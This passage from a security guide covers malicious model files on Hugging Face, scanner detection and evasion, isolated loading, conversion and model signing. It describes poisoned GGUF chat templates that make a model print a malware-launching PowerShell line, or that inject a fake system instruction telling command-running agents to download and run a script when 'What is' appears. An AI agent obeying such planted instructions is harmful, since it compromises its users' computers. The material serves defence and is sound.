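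JFrog's account covers a single publisher and gives no estimate of how common such repositories are. It is better evidence about the defaults, because a user with current software and default settings would have been safe from all three routes. However, the flaws in Transformers and Diffusers show that such defaults can fail.

### GGUF files with a program after the last tensor

GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on personal computers. NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF* contrasts it with a safetensors repository, which spreads the settings over several JSON files. A GGUF file holds all the settings, including the chat template, followed by a table of tensors and the weights. If the file had no settings and w were its only tensor, w's numbers would occupy bytes 96 to 111.

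Programs that load GGUF files read tensors from the positions listed in the tensor table and ignore anything after the last tensor. An attacker can therefore append a program to the file without changing how the model works. A safetensors reader rejects a file with extra bytes at the end.

Düzgün (2026) reports an attack of this kind in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, published on his site Malspark. On 26 November 2026, he scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones from two accounts.

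An account called Mir2k published two of them. After the last tensor, each file contained a Windows program that gives an attacker remote control of the computer. One file had about half a megabyte of filler after the program, so a scanner that reads only the last few kilobytes would miss it. In the other, compression removed the byte patterns that scanners recognise. Both models had harmless chat templates until 26 November, when Mir2k replaced them with ones that instructed the model to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, Windows' command language. If the user copied and ran that line, it extracted the program from the model file and started it.

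The other three models came from an account called timdedid and targeted AI agents that can run commands. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) identifies the trigger as the phrase "What is". When a user's message contained this phrase, the template inserted a fake system instruction to download and run a script. Düzgün could not recover the second stage of this attack.

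The five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November, but Düzgün's title wrongly calls these downloads victims. He acknowledges that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. The two Mir2k models had 1,946 of the downloads, and anyone who downloaded them before 26 November got the hidden program without the template that launches it. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that Hugging Face then disabled all five repositories, but that a copy of one timdedid model was still available from Ollama, another model library.

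Düzgün's total of five covers only the techniques he looked for, harmful instructions in chat templates and data hidden in GGUF files. ThreatRoundup reports 572,184 templates in the scan, and Faisal reports 226,310 GGUF repositories. The scan would not detect a hostile module in `auto_map`, a kernel field in `config.json` or a `None.py`. It would also miss malware in the low-order bits of the weights, which researchers demonstrated in 2021 as EvilModel. It could not have found JFrog's 13 repositories because Hugging Face had disabled them two days earlier.

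The total also depends on what counts as a malicious template. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time*, a separate study of GGUF files, found templates in nearly all of them and treats what makes a template "concerning" as an open question. The total of five is best read as a minimum for two techniques on one day.

### Loading the file or taking a further step

Some attacks work only if the victim runs a script by hand. *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (The Hacker News, May 2026) describes a repository that copied the description of a genuine OpenAI model and included instructions to run `start.bat` or `loader.py`. Running the script on Windows installed a program that stole browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Loading the weights with `from_pretrained` would not have run either file.

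That repository recorded about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours. Pluto cites the figure as proof that even a clumsy attack can spread quickly, but The Hacker News reports that the attackers are suspected of inflating it to make the repository look popular.

| Hostile file | What starts the code |
|---|---|
| Pickle | Loading it with an unrestricted unpickler |
| Python module in `auto_map` | Loading the model with `trust_remote_code=True` |
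| `config.json` with a kernel field | Loading the model in a vulnerable version of Transformers, with `kernels` installed |
| `None.py` | Loading the model in a vulnerable version of Diffusers |
| Chat template that escapes from Jinja | Formatting a conversation without a sandbox |
| Mir2k's GGUF files | Loading the model, chatting with it and running the command it prints |
| timdedid's GGUF files | Giving the model's agent access to a command line and typing the trigger phrase |
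| `loader.py` or `start.bat` | Running the script by hand |

The first four can do damage before `from_pretrained` returns, so the first load has to happen on an isolated machine. A test load would show nothing unusual for the two GGUF campaigns. A user would have to read the chat template and reread it after every update, since Mir2k changed its templates days after uploading the models.

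## What model scanners detect and miss

A static scanner reads a model file without loading it, so a malicious pickle can't run during the scan. Most look for names, such as the functions a pickle imports or the layer types in a Keras file. This catches simple attacks but misses attacks that use a name the scanner doesn't know or a file it can't open. These scanners also flag harmless models that use the names they look for.

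### How static scanners work

To scan a pickle, a program steps through the instructions and lists every function and class that the file would import. For the altered checkpoint that prints "hello", the list is:

```
builtins.print
torch._utils._rebuild_tensor_v2
torch.FloatStorage
collections.OrderedDict
```

The scanner then compares this list with its rules. A blocklist contains names known to be dangerous, such as `os.system`, so it would catch this file only if its maintainers had added `print`. An allowlist, like the one in PyTorch's restricted loader, contains permitted names, so it would catch `print` but also flag any legitimate function that the maintainers had left out.

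*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares three widely used open-source scanners. Protect AI's ModelScan uses a blocklist, Trail of Bits' Fickling uses an allowlist, and Picklescan, which Hugging Face uses for its own pickle scan, combines the two. Hugging Face also displays the imports next to each pickle and highlights suspicious ones so users can judge for themselves.

A list of imports doesn't show what a file does with them. For example, Python's `getattr` function fetches an object's attribute by name, so a model can use it to find a method of one of its own layers, and an attacker can use it to reach a dangerous function. Fickling can help by decompiling the pickle into Python-like code, where the inserted instructions would appear as a call to `print` with the argument "hello".

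*Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) takes this further with MalHug, a tool that extracts any program stored as text in a function's arguments and traces how data moves through it. For example, MalHug looks for code that reads the machine's environment variables and passes them to a network request. It also searches for known patterns, such as shell commands that give an attacker remote control.

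A scanner can parse the JSON in a Keras file and look for `Lambda` layers. MalHug also decompiles the bytecode inside them, so a reviewer can see what each layer does. In a SavedModel, MalHug searches for operations such as `ReadFile` and `WriteFile` but only marks the model as potentially unsafe. Zhao and colleagues chose that label because these operations can't directly run system commands. However, Zhu and colleagues achieved code execution by writing files, so models marked this way need further inspection.

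### Eleven uploads to Hugging Face

Digregorio and colleagues examined five model hubs and found that only Hugging Face documented automatic scanning. When they tested it, the site showed results from four scanners: Picklescan, the general antivirus program ClamAV, and services from Protect AI and JFrog. The final label was the most severe of the four results. In October 2025, VirusTotal (2025) announced that its results would also appear on Hugging Face's file pages.

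With Hugging Face's permission, the researchers uploaded eleven files. Six exploited the flaws the researchers had found in Keras and in Skops, a format for scikit-learn models that describes each model in JSON. The other five were Keras models for comparison. Every malicious file opened a command shell when loaded. The researchers did not disguise the files, and the CVEs had been public for several weeks.

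Picklescan returned "not a pickle" for all eleven files, and ClamAV returned "No issue" for all eleven. The other results varied:

| Upload | Malicious? | Protect AI | JFrog | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `.keras`, `subprocess.run` as a layer | Yes | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| `.keras`, misuse of Keras's own functions | Yes | Suspicious | Stuck in queue | None |
| `.h5`, malicious `Lambda` layer | Yes | No result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
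| `.skops`, first validation flaw | Yes | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
| `.skops`, second validation flaw | Yes | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
| Pickle with the extension `.skops` | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| `.keras`, malicious `Lambda` layer | Yes | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| `.h5`, harmless `Lambda` layer | No | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| `.keras`, harmless `Lambda` layer | No | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
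| `.h5`, no `Lambda` layer | No | No issue | No issue | Safe |
| `.keras`, no `Lambda` layer | No | No issue | No issue | Safe |

Four of the seven malicious files were labelled "Unsafe", two were labelled "Safe" and one never got a label. Of the four harmless files, two were labelled "Unsafe".

The most serious failure involved the two Skops files. Neither Protect AI nor JFrog supported the format, but Protect AI reported "No issue" instead of flagging the format as unsupported, and Hugging Face combined the results into an overall rating of "Safe". Hugging Face had introduced Skops as a more secure way to share models.

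In the `Lambda` tests, a scanner's flag did not reliably indicate malicious code. JFrog labelled every `Lambda` model "Unsafe" and reported malicious code in the layers of the harmless ones. Protect AI did worse on the `.keras` versions, where it marked the harmless layer as suspicious and passed the malicious one.

Picklescan missed the renamed pickle because of its extension. When the researchers uploaded the file as `.pkl`, `.pt`, `.h5` or `.onnx`, Picklescan recognised it as a malicious pickle, but it classified the same file as "not a pickle" when the extension was `.skops`, `.keras` or `.json`. The vulnerable Skops function chose its loader based on the file's contents, not its extension, so it would unpickle a file that Picklescan had skipped.

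Using several scanners helped, because only Protect AI caught the `subprocess.run` attack, and its result was enough to make the final label "Unsafe". However, Hugging Face had announced new Protect AI rules after that CVE became public and had cited it as an example. The result is therefore evidence that scanners can be updated to detect a published attack, but it is little evidence of how well they detect new ones.

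### Flags and confirmed attacks

Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million Hugging Face repositories by 1 April 2025. The scans found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, or about seven per flagged model. This count combines two levels of severity, and the Hugging Face test shows that a model can be labelled "suspicious" just because it has a `Lambda` layer.

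People have mistaken such flags for attacks before. In an earlier scan of more than 400,000 models, Protect AI found 3,354 that used functions able to execute arbitrary code. Axios' *New tool will scan AI models for malware* (2024) reported that these 3,354 models "had malicious code". But many legitimate models use such functions, so their presence doesn't show that a model is malicious.

The figure of 91 malicious models comes from Zhao and colleagues, who ran MalHug for three months on a copy of Hugging Face at the financial technology company Ant Group. MalHug scanned 705,991 models and found about one malicious model in every 7,800. Seventy-six of the 91 used pickle or a related format, and the other 15 used Keras `Lambda` layers. Attackers had uploaded the files between March 2022 and June 2024. The researchers classed some of the 91 as proofs of concept that did no direct harm.

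They raised far more raw flags. Pickles in the collection used `getattr` 3,775 times. The researchers found no malicious uses, but Hugging Face marked the function as unsafe.

A more recent search found a higher rate. Ali and Case scanned 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026 and confirmed 41 as malicious, or about one in 2,600. They found none among 40,000 models on Kaggle and ModelScope, another model hub. The two studies used different tools and covered different periods, so the higher rate doesn't prove that attacks have become more common. All 41 used pickle or a format that can contain it. Ali and Case excluded 0.2% of models, including Flax and JAX models, so the results don't cover them.

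They also ran four static scanners on 10,000 of the models and checked every flag by hand. The scanners flagged 565 models between them, of which only eight (about 1.4%) were malicious. Malicious files are so rare that even a scanner with a low error rate will mostly flag harmless ones.

Labels on popular models can be just as misleading. Qin and colleagues studied Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 with more than 1,000 downloads a month. Of the 8,859 pickle files with a scan result, Hugging Face labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers inspected all 21 and found nothing malicious. Most were image-recognition models from the YOLO family, which use `getattr` when they load. Harmless files are overrepresented in this sample, because a malicious repository is less likely to stay online long enough to become popular.

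### Error rates on labelled files

Two 2026 studies ran scanners on collections of models that researchers had already classified as benign or malicious. Ali and Case reused the models that Kellas and colleagues had used to test PickleBall. Qin and colleagues combined most of those models with newer files, for a total of 959 benign and 92 malicious models. Each team also tested its own scanner.

| Scanner | Malicious files missed, Ali and Case | False alarms, Ali and Case | Files scanned, Qin and colleagues | Malicious files missed, Qin and colleagues | False alarms, Qin and colleagues |
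|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 9 of 84 | 16 of 252 | 79.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| Picklescan | 5 of 84 | 16 of 252 | 98.3% | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | 82 of 84 | 252 of 252 | 98.9% | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| ModelAudit | 2 of 84 | 91 of 252 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| ModelShield (Ali and Case) | 37 of 84 | 0 of 252 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| DITTO (Qin and colleagues) | Not tested | Not tested | 100% | 0% | 0.7% |

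The studies disagree about Fickling, even though they tested mostly the same malicious files. Ali and Case report that it couldn't parse PyTorch archives and crashed on some instructions, while Qin and colleagues report that it scanned almost everything. The results may differ because Ali and Case counted a failed scan as an error whichever kind of file it was. Until someone reconciles the two results, neither study's miss rate is a reliable measure of Fickling's performance. Both studies found that Fickling flags nearly every real model under its default allowlist, because the list permits only a few built-in Python names and most models also need names from machine-learning libraries.

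Picklescan's results also differ, probably because the teams counted different warnings as detections. Picklescan warns about unknown imports as well as dangerous ones. If Qin and colleagues counted both, that would explain why they recorded more false alarms and no misses.

The miss rates from Qin and colleagues also leave out files that a scanner failed to read. Seven of their 92 malicious files used packaging that Picklescan, ModelScan and Fickling couldn't handle. Picklescan therefore had a miss rate of 0% even though it didn't detect all 92. The published figures imply that ModelScan missed seven malicious files and couldn't scan nine others, so it failed to warn about 16 of the 92.

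DITTO got its low error rates by analyzing how a pickle uses each import. It simulates the instructions without making any risky calls, keeps the steps that involve unfamiliar functions, and uses a large language model to judge whether they look malicious. DITTO missed 24 malicious files with GPT-4.1-nano but made no errors with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite. An attacker could put text in the pickle to mislead the language model. This attack failed in one preliminary case, but that is too little testing to rule it out.

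Unlike static scanners, ModelShield loads and runs each model in a monitored process, records requests to the operating system, and looks for harmful sequences, such as reading a private key and then sending data over the network. This avoided false alarms but missed 37 malicious files. In 23 of these, the inserted code ran but did nothing harmful, and in 16 of those it only printed a message. Four others needed Windows, and five needed Python packages that the test machine lacked. Ali and Case stress that none of the 37 was a classification error, but ModelShield still would not have warned users about code that should not have been there.

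How researchers define "malicious" therefore affects these rates. GPT-4.1-nano's misses in DITTO were also mostly harmless demonstrations. A tool that ignores them is suitable for counting real attacks but less so for deciding which files to load, because a file that only prints a message has still been altered.

### Evasion

An attacker can download the open-source scanners and test a file against them before publishing it. The attacker can evade scanners that search for names by replacing a blocked function with a less familiar one that has the same effect, or by packaging the pickle so that the framework can open it but the scanner can't.

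Ali and Case measured both with 25 variants, mostly from earlier work by Liu and colleagues:

| Scanner | Detected, of 15 function substitutions | Detected, of 10 packaging variants |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 7 | 2 |
| Picklescan | 11 | 3 |
| Fickling | 15 | 3 |
| ModelAudit | 14 | 5 |
| ModelShield | 15 | 10 |

Function substitution is easier to handle, since scanner maintainers can add the new names to a blocklist. Packaging was harder for every static scanner. To keep up, maintainers have to copy how each framework loads files, including old formats that few people still use. DITTO avoids much of this work by letting the framework open the file and then intercepting the pickle before it runs.

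Ali and Case also tested the scanners on the four TensorFlow attacks by Zhu and colleagues. ModelScan flagged two and ModelAudit flagged all four, but both tools gave the same warnings for harmless models that used the same operations, so Ali and Case didn't count these as detections. That is fair if the test is whether a scanner can tell malicious models from harmless ones, though a cautious user might still want to see the warning.

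Attackers already use such methods. On 27 March 2026, someone uploaded a repository presented as a Qwen2 language model. Its PyTorch file gave the attacker remote control of the victim's machine and used an older archive layout that some scanners can't read. The repository had 108 downloads in three days, and none of Hugging Face's scanners flagged it. The file's size was still a clue, because it was 10.2 kilobytes and a genuine model of that type would have needed about 300 megabytes.

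### A first filter or a false reassurance

Scanning a model takes little time. In Ali and Case's tests, Picklescan took a median of 0.07 seconds per model and ModelScan 2.33 seconds, compared with 12.3 seconds for ModelShield. A hub can therefore check every upload, investigate the flagged files and remove the malicious ones before many people download them.

The benefit of scanning depends heavily on the scanner. Of the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found on Hugging Face, ModelScan detected 12, Picklescan 23, Fickling 33 and ModelAudit 38. ModelAudit missed the other three because its scans never finished, and a hub could hold back files whose scans don't finish. These detection rates may be too high or too low, because the 41 include only models that ModelShield caught. In the sample of 10,000, ModelShield missed three of the eight malicious models that the static scanners and manual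 checks found.

Users can find a scanner's warning hard to act on. Hugging Face's scanner highlighted suspicious imports in a harmless flair model with more than a million downloads. Kellas and colleagues had to review the pickle's operations and then read flair's source code to establish that the model was harmless. Few users will do that for each model, and people who often see false alarms may start to ignore warnings.

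A "Safe" label encourages people to stop checking. In the survey by Digregorio and colleagues, 39 of 53 participants said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub with built-in scanners. The label doesn't show which scanners supported the file's format. A scan of model files may also skip the Python modules beside them, which were the route of attack in one repository that JFrog reported.

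Hugging Face warns in its documentation that its pickle scan is "not 100% foolproof" and leaves the final check to the user. But users who see a one-word label on a model's page may never read that warning. Digregorio and colleagues recommend treating scanners as a first line of defence, like antivirus software, and ask hubs to make their labels more transparent. Hugging Face could start by showing "format not supported" when no scanner can read a file, which would have prevented the two malicious Skops files from being labelled "Safe".

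## Choosing, publishing and loading a model file

The table compares the file types by what they hold and what they can do to the person who loads them.

| File and loader | Contents | Can it run code by design? | Known loader flaws | Maintainers' position on untrusted files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safetensors | Weights | No | Missing overflow check and appended data, until the 2023 fixes | Hugging Face offers it as the safe alternative to pickle |
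| PyTorch pickle, `weights_only=True` | Weights | No | CVE-2025-32434 before 2.6.0, CVE-2026-24747 before 2.10.0 | PyTorch patches bypasses but warns against untrusted files |
| Any pickle, unrestricted loader | Weights or whole objects | Yes, at load time | The danger is in the design | PyTorch: never load an untrusted file this way |
| TorchScript | Weights and a program | Yes, mostly at run time | Memory corruption before 2.2.0 | The same as running untrusted code |
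| `.pt2` package | Weights, a graph, sometimes machine code | Yes, at load time and run time | CVE-2026-4538 in 2.10.0, with no fixed version on record | Never load one from an untrusted source |
| SavedModel | Weights and a graph | Yes, mostly at run time | Asset paths that lead outside the directory | TensorFlow: the same as running untrusted code |
| TensorFlow checkpoint | Weights | No | CVE-2021-41203 (integer overflows and crashes from invalid files), fixed in 2.7.0 | The risk depends on the code that uses the values |
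| TFLite | Weights and a graph | Only through operations in the app, at run time | Memory errors from crafted files, including CVE-2020-15211 and CVE-2022-23558, since patched | The same as SavedModel |
| `.keras`, `safe_mode=True` | Weights and layers | No | Repeated bypasses, with the latest fixes in 3.15.0 | Keras patches bypasses, but Google's security staff do not call safe mode a boundary |
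| `.keras`, `safe_mode=False` | Weights and layers | Yes, at load time and run time | The danger is in the design | Keras warns of arbitrary code execution |
| Full-model `.h5` | Weights and layers | Yes, unless safe mode is on | Keras ignored safe mode before 3.11.3 | The same as `.keras` |
| Weights-only `.h5` | Weights | No | Links to other local files, up to 3.14.0 | Keras patches these flaws |
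| Flax MessagePack | Weights | No | None confirmed, though a file can exhaust memory | Flax limits the format to simple arrays |
| Orbax directory | Weights | Only through handlers that the user registers | One unconfirmed path traversal | The user's program chooses the handlers |
| `jax.export` file | A computation | Only through functions already registered, at run time | None confirmed | JAX restricts custom calls at export, not on loading |

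The third column should matter most when choosing a format, because an update can fix a flaw in a loader, but a format that runs code by design will still run it after the update.

### What to publish

The choice depends on whether recipients have the code that defines the model:

1. If they have the code or can install it, publish a weight file, preferably safetensors.
2. If they can't run the code, for example because their server has no Python, publish a full-model file and treat it as software. Give it a version number, publish the source that produced it, list any operations that use files or the network, and sign the release.
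3. In either case, remove older pickle versions, because some programs will load them if they are there.

Publishing weights and Python code separately, as PyTorch recommends, lets recipients review the code once and keep it when new weights come out. PyTorch also warns that people can sometimes recover training data from the weights, especially if the model has overfitted (memorized details of its training examples). No file format prevents this, so a publisher that trained on private records has to consider the risk before releasing the weights.

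Suppose a company has fine-tuned a Llama-type language model in PyTorch. The Transformers library already has the code for it, so the company publishes safetensors weights, `config.json`, the tokenizer files and the chat template, with no Python code. If the company had changed the architecture, it could release the new model class as an ordinary Python package with numbered versions.

The public release doesn't need the optimizer's state, which is useful only for resuming training. Colleagues who exchange full training checkpoints can still avoid the unrestricted unpickler. NVIDIA's *serialization* page documents `safe_save`, which converts known types into ones that the restricted loader accepts, and `safe_load`, which sets `weights_only=True` by default.

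**A TensorFlow model for a server.** TensorFlow Serving needs a SavedModel, but the publisher doesn't always have to supply it. If the team that runs the server has the model's source code, the publisher can send a checkpoint instead. The team restores the checkpoint into its own copy of the model and exports the SavedModel itself, so the server doesn't run a graph written by an outsider.

If the team doesn't have the source, it has to accept the publisher's SavedModel and keep it isolated as long as it is in service. TensorFlow notes that its model server runs the graphs from several SavedModels in parallel, so models from different publishers should have separate servers. The team also shouldn't expose `tf.train.Server`, a component for distributed computing, to an untrusted network, because it accepts connections from anywhere and executes any graph it receives. PyTorch says that TorchServe,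 a server for PyTorch models, lets users register models from any web address unless the operator sets `allowed_urls`.

A researcher who publishes a Flax model's code with a paper needs to add only the parameters. Safetensors is the best choice if PyTorch users may want them too, and MessagePack is adequate if only Flax users will load them. An Orbax directory is more practical for a model too large for one machine.

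The example in Orbax's export guide also saves the final parameters separately with `save_pytree`. Most researchers should publish only that output. The training states contain more than readers need, and publishing the SavedModel would mean releasing software along with the parameters.

### How to load someone else's model

A recipient can follow these steps in order:

1. Choose the safetensors file if there is one, and get the model's code from a maintained package.
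2. Download an exact revision and record its commit hash.
3. Verify the publisher's signature, if there is one.
4. Update the loader and the libraries it depends on.
5. Keep `trust_remote_code=False`, `weights_only=True` and `safe_mode=True`.
6. Isolate any file that can execute code, and any file that loads only with a protection switched off.

In Transformers, one call covers most of this:

```python
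model = AutoModel.from_pretrained(
    "some-lab/tiny",
    revision="<full commit hash>",
    use_safetensors=True,
    trust_remote_code=False,
)
```

`use_safetensors=True` stops Transformers from falling back to a pickle in the same repository.

The commit hash in `revision` pins the whole repository, including its settings and chat template. Hugging Face stores large files outside Git, but the commit records each one's SHA-256 hash, so the pin covers the weights as well. Users who pin a commit keep getting it even if it is malicious, and they receive later corrections only if they choose a new hash.

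To get the fixes in this table and the earlier sections, users need PyTorch 2.10.0 or later, Keras 3.15.0 or later, a Transformers release after 5.8.1 and a Diffusers release after 0.39.0. A dependency checker can report newer advisories.

PyTorch's advice on step 5 can seem contradictory. Its notes on serialization recommend `weights_only=False` for old checkpoints that contain a whole module, but its security policy forbids that setting for untrusted checkpoints. The two are compatible only if the recommendation is meant for checkpoints from trusted publishers. A whole-module file from an unknown publisher should be loaded only in an isolated environment, even if the file is old.

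### What isolation requires

The aim is to leave malicious code with nothing to steal and nowhere to send it. This Docker command runs a conversion script in a container with most of the necessary limits:

```
docker run --rm --network none --read-only \
  --user 1000:1000 --cap-drop ALL \
  --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --memory 8g --memory-swap 8g --pids-limit 128 \
  --tmpfs /tmp:size=1g --workdir /tmp \
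  --mount type=bind,src=/srv/incoming,dst=/model,readonly \
  --mount type=bind,src=/srv/converted,dst=/out \
  model-loader python /app/convert.py
```

| Limit | How the command sets it | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| No credentials | It passes in no passwords, keys or home directory | Theft of access to other systems |
| No network | `--network none` | Sending data out, downloading a second program, or asking a cloud provider's internal service for credentials |
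| Few files | A read-only system, one input folder and one output folder | Reading private files or altering programs |
| Limited memory | 8 GB with no extra swap space | A huge array that stalls the whole machine |

The user has to download the model and build the `model-loader` image beforehand, because the container can't fetch anything. The output folder also needs a size limit, which this command doesn't set.

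GitLab lists a flaw in which Keras versions before 3.14.0 checked the paths in an archive against the working directory instead of the folder where the files would go. Many containers start in `/`, the top of the file system, so the check would accept a path to almost any file. The command above starts in `/tmp` and makes the rest of the system read-only.

A container shares its host's operating-system kernel, so code that exploits a kernel flaw can escape the container. PyTorch warns that loading an untrusted model archive into TorchServe inside a container "does not guarantee isolation". For an executable file from a stranger, it's better to run the container inside a virtual machine that holds nothing else, and to delete that machine afterwards. PyTorch takes a similar precaution with its own releases by running every build on a machine that exists only for that job, so an intruder can't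 persist from one build to the next.

The TensorFlow project cites research suggesting that one program may be able to read another's data through a shared GPU, and warns that GPU bugs might let attackers leave malicious code running. Conversion doesn't need a GPU, so the simplest precaution is to run the container without one.

If the file contains a program, it has to stay isolated after the first load, because the harmful part may run only on a particular input. A production server has to receive requests, but it can accept them from a single internal address and block all outgoing connections. PyTorch advises against giving sensitive data to an untrusted model even in a sandbox.

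### Converting an old pickle checkpoint

Suppose a laboratory finds `old.bin`, a PyTorch checkpoint from 2021, and wants a safetensors copy.

The laboratory downloads the file by commit hash, records its SHA-256 hash and places it in the isolated container's input folder. Before loading the arrays, it can list their names, number types and shapes with PyTorch's `FakeTensorMode`, which allows a checkpoint to be inspected without allocating memory for its data. The list would reveal an abnormally large array. `torch.load` still reads the pickle in this mode, so the laboratory must keep the restricted loader on.

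**Load, export and compare.** The script does all three:

```python
import torch
from safetensors.torch import save_file, load_file

old = torch.load("/model/old.bin", map_location="cpu", weights_only=True)
old = old.get("state_dict", old)
new = {name: t.detach().clone().contiguous() for name, t in old.items()}
save_file(new, "/out/model.safetensors", metadata={"format": "pt"})

back = load_file("/out/model.safetensors")
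assert back.keys() == old.keys()
for name, t in old.items():
    assert back[name].dtype == t.dtype
    assert back[name].shape == t.shape
    assert torch.equal(back[name], t), name
```

The second line of the conversion handles checkpoints that keep their weights under the key "state_dict", next to other training data. For w, the conversion produces a 112-byte file, which is longer than the earlier 88-byte example because the header now includes the label `"format":"pt"`.

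An older Hugging Face conversion script makes similar checks. It reloads the new file, compares every array with `torch.equal`, and checks the sizes of the two files. It also compares which names are missing, unexpected or mismatched for each version. `torch.equal` treats "not a number" values as unequal to themselves, so an array that contains one fails the check even if the copy is exact.

Tied weights can make a correct conversion look wrong. Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* explains that the format doesn't store shared arrays, both because TensorFlow has no equivalent and because sharing would interfere with loading one array at a time. The script above gives each name its own copy, which makes the file larger but keeps the list of names the same. Hugging Face's current script keeps one name and drops the others, so the model's code has to reconnect them. It won't convert the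 file if none of the names covers the whole block of shared memory.

If the restricted loader rejects the file, the laboratory can read the code behind the missing names and allow them. It can instead set `weights_only=False` inside the disposable virtual machine, but this makes the script's comparison much less reliable, because hostile code in the same process could change the weights before the script copies them or replace `torch.equal` with a function that always returns true.

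A better check is to compare the raw bytes of the two files on a separate, clean machine, without unpickling anything. In PyTorch's ZIP layout, `data/0` holds the 16 raw bytes of w, which should match the last 16 bytes of the safetensors file. For larger models, `pickletools` can safely list the instructions in `data.pkl`, which show which stored file belongs to each name. The clean machine should open the converted file only with a safetensors reader, because the process that wrote it may have been compromised.

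**Discard.** Once the copy passes and gives the same outputs as the original on a few test inputs, the laboratory deletes `old.bin` from its repository, shared drives and download caches. It keeps the recorded hash in case someone asks where the weights came from. Deleting a file in Git doesn't remove it from earlier commits, so the laboratory needs to tell anyone who has pinned an old revision that they will still download the pickle.

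Hugging Face's *Convert weights to safetensors* recommends an online service as the easiest way to convert models already on its hub. Owners who use it don't have to unpickle the file, but researchers have hijacked the service before, so owners should compare the proposed file with the original before merging it.

### Checksums and signatures

A cryptographic checksum, or hash, is a short value calculated from a file's contents. Changing w's last entry from 4 to 5 would change the file's SHA-256 hash, and no one knows a practical way to make a different file with the original hash. Checking the hash is only useful if the expected value comes from somewhere the attacker doesn't control.

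A digital signature ties the hash to a publisher. The publisher signs with a private key, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard for models called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe. Signing a model involves three steps:

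1. The tool calculates a hash for every file in the model's folder.
2. It lists those hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the signature in a separate file, leaving the model unchanged.

One signature covers the weights, settings and tokenizer. If someone replaced the chat template in a signed repository, verification would fail even though the weights were intact. A verifier also has to reject files that aren't in the signed manifest, or an attacker could add a `None.py` without changing any other file.

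The recipient's command names the signer they expect:

```
model_signing verify tiny/ --signature tiny.sig \
  --identity "<publisher's identity>" \
  --identity_provider "<login service>"
```

According to the *model-signing 1.1.1* documentation, the tool checks the signature first and then recalculates the hashes. Checking the signer's identity is essential, since an attacker can produce a valid signature in their own name.

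This example uses Sigstore, a service that lets publishers sign without keeping a long-term key. The publisher logs in, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate and records the event in a public log. Publishers who watch the log can notice signatures that someone else made in their name. OMS also works with ordinary keys and company certificates.

| Check | What a match proves | How a malicious file could still pass |
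|---|---|---|
| Hash on the download page | The file matches the page | The attacker changed both |
| Commit hash | The repository is in the state that the user chose | That state was already malicious |
| Signed Git commit | The holder of a certain key signed the commit | The attacker stole the key or deceived its owner |
| OMS signature | A certain identity signed this set of files | The attacker stole the identity or altered the model before signing |

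Adoption of model signing was limited in 2025, the latest year for which these projects give details. *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025. Users who follow NVIDIA's instructions also download the certificate from NGC, so an attacker who controlled the catalog could replace the model, signature and certificate together. Users can reduce this risk by checking signatures with a certificate they saved earlier.

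It is less clear how far Kaggle, Google's model hub, has adopted OMS. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes OMS as integrated into Kaggle but also calls the work an experiment and a prototype. Pearcy (2025), in *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains*, likewise wrote that Google was prototyping it, so "pilot" is the safer description. In this design, Kaggle signs each model during upload with the uploader's identity. This is convenient, but it can't detect changes made between training and upload. Maruseac, who leads the signing project, recommends signing a model when it is trained and verifying it at every use.

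Hugging Face lets users sign their commits with GPG, a general signing tool. According to Hugging Face's documentation, this guarantees a file's origin but not its safety. Publishers can also add an OMS signature to a Hugging Face repository themselves, because the signature is just another file.

A signature does not show how a model behaves. An attacker can sign their own malware, and an honest publisher can sign a model without knowing that someone has tampered with it. Pearcy cites the SolarWinds attack, in which backdoored software libraries went undetected for months, partly because they carried a valid certificate. He recommends scanning models as well as signing them. His employer, HiddenLayer, sells a scanner, but the two checks do detect different problems. Since a malicious file can pass both, a valid signature is not a good reason to set `weights_only=False` or to run a SavedModel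 outside its sandbox.
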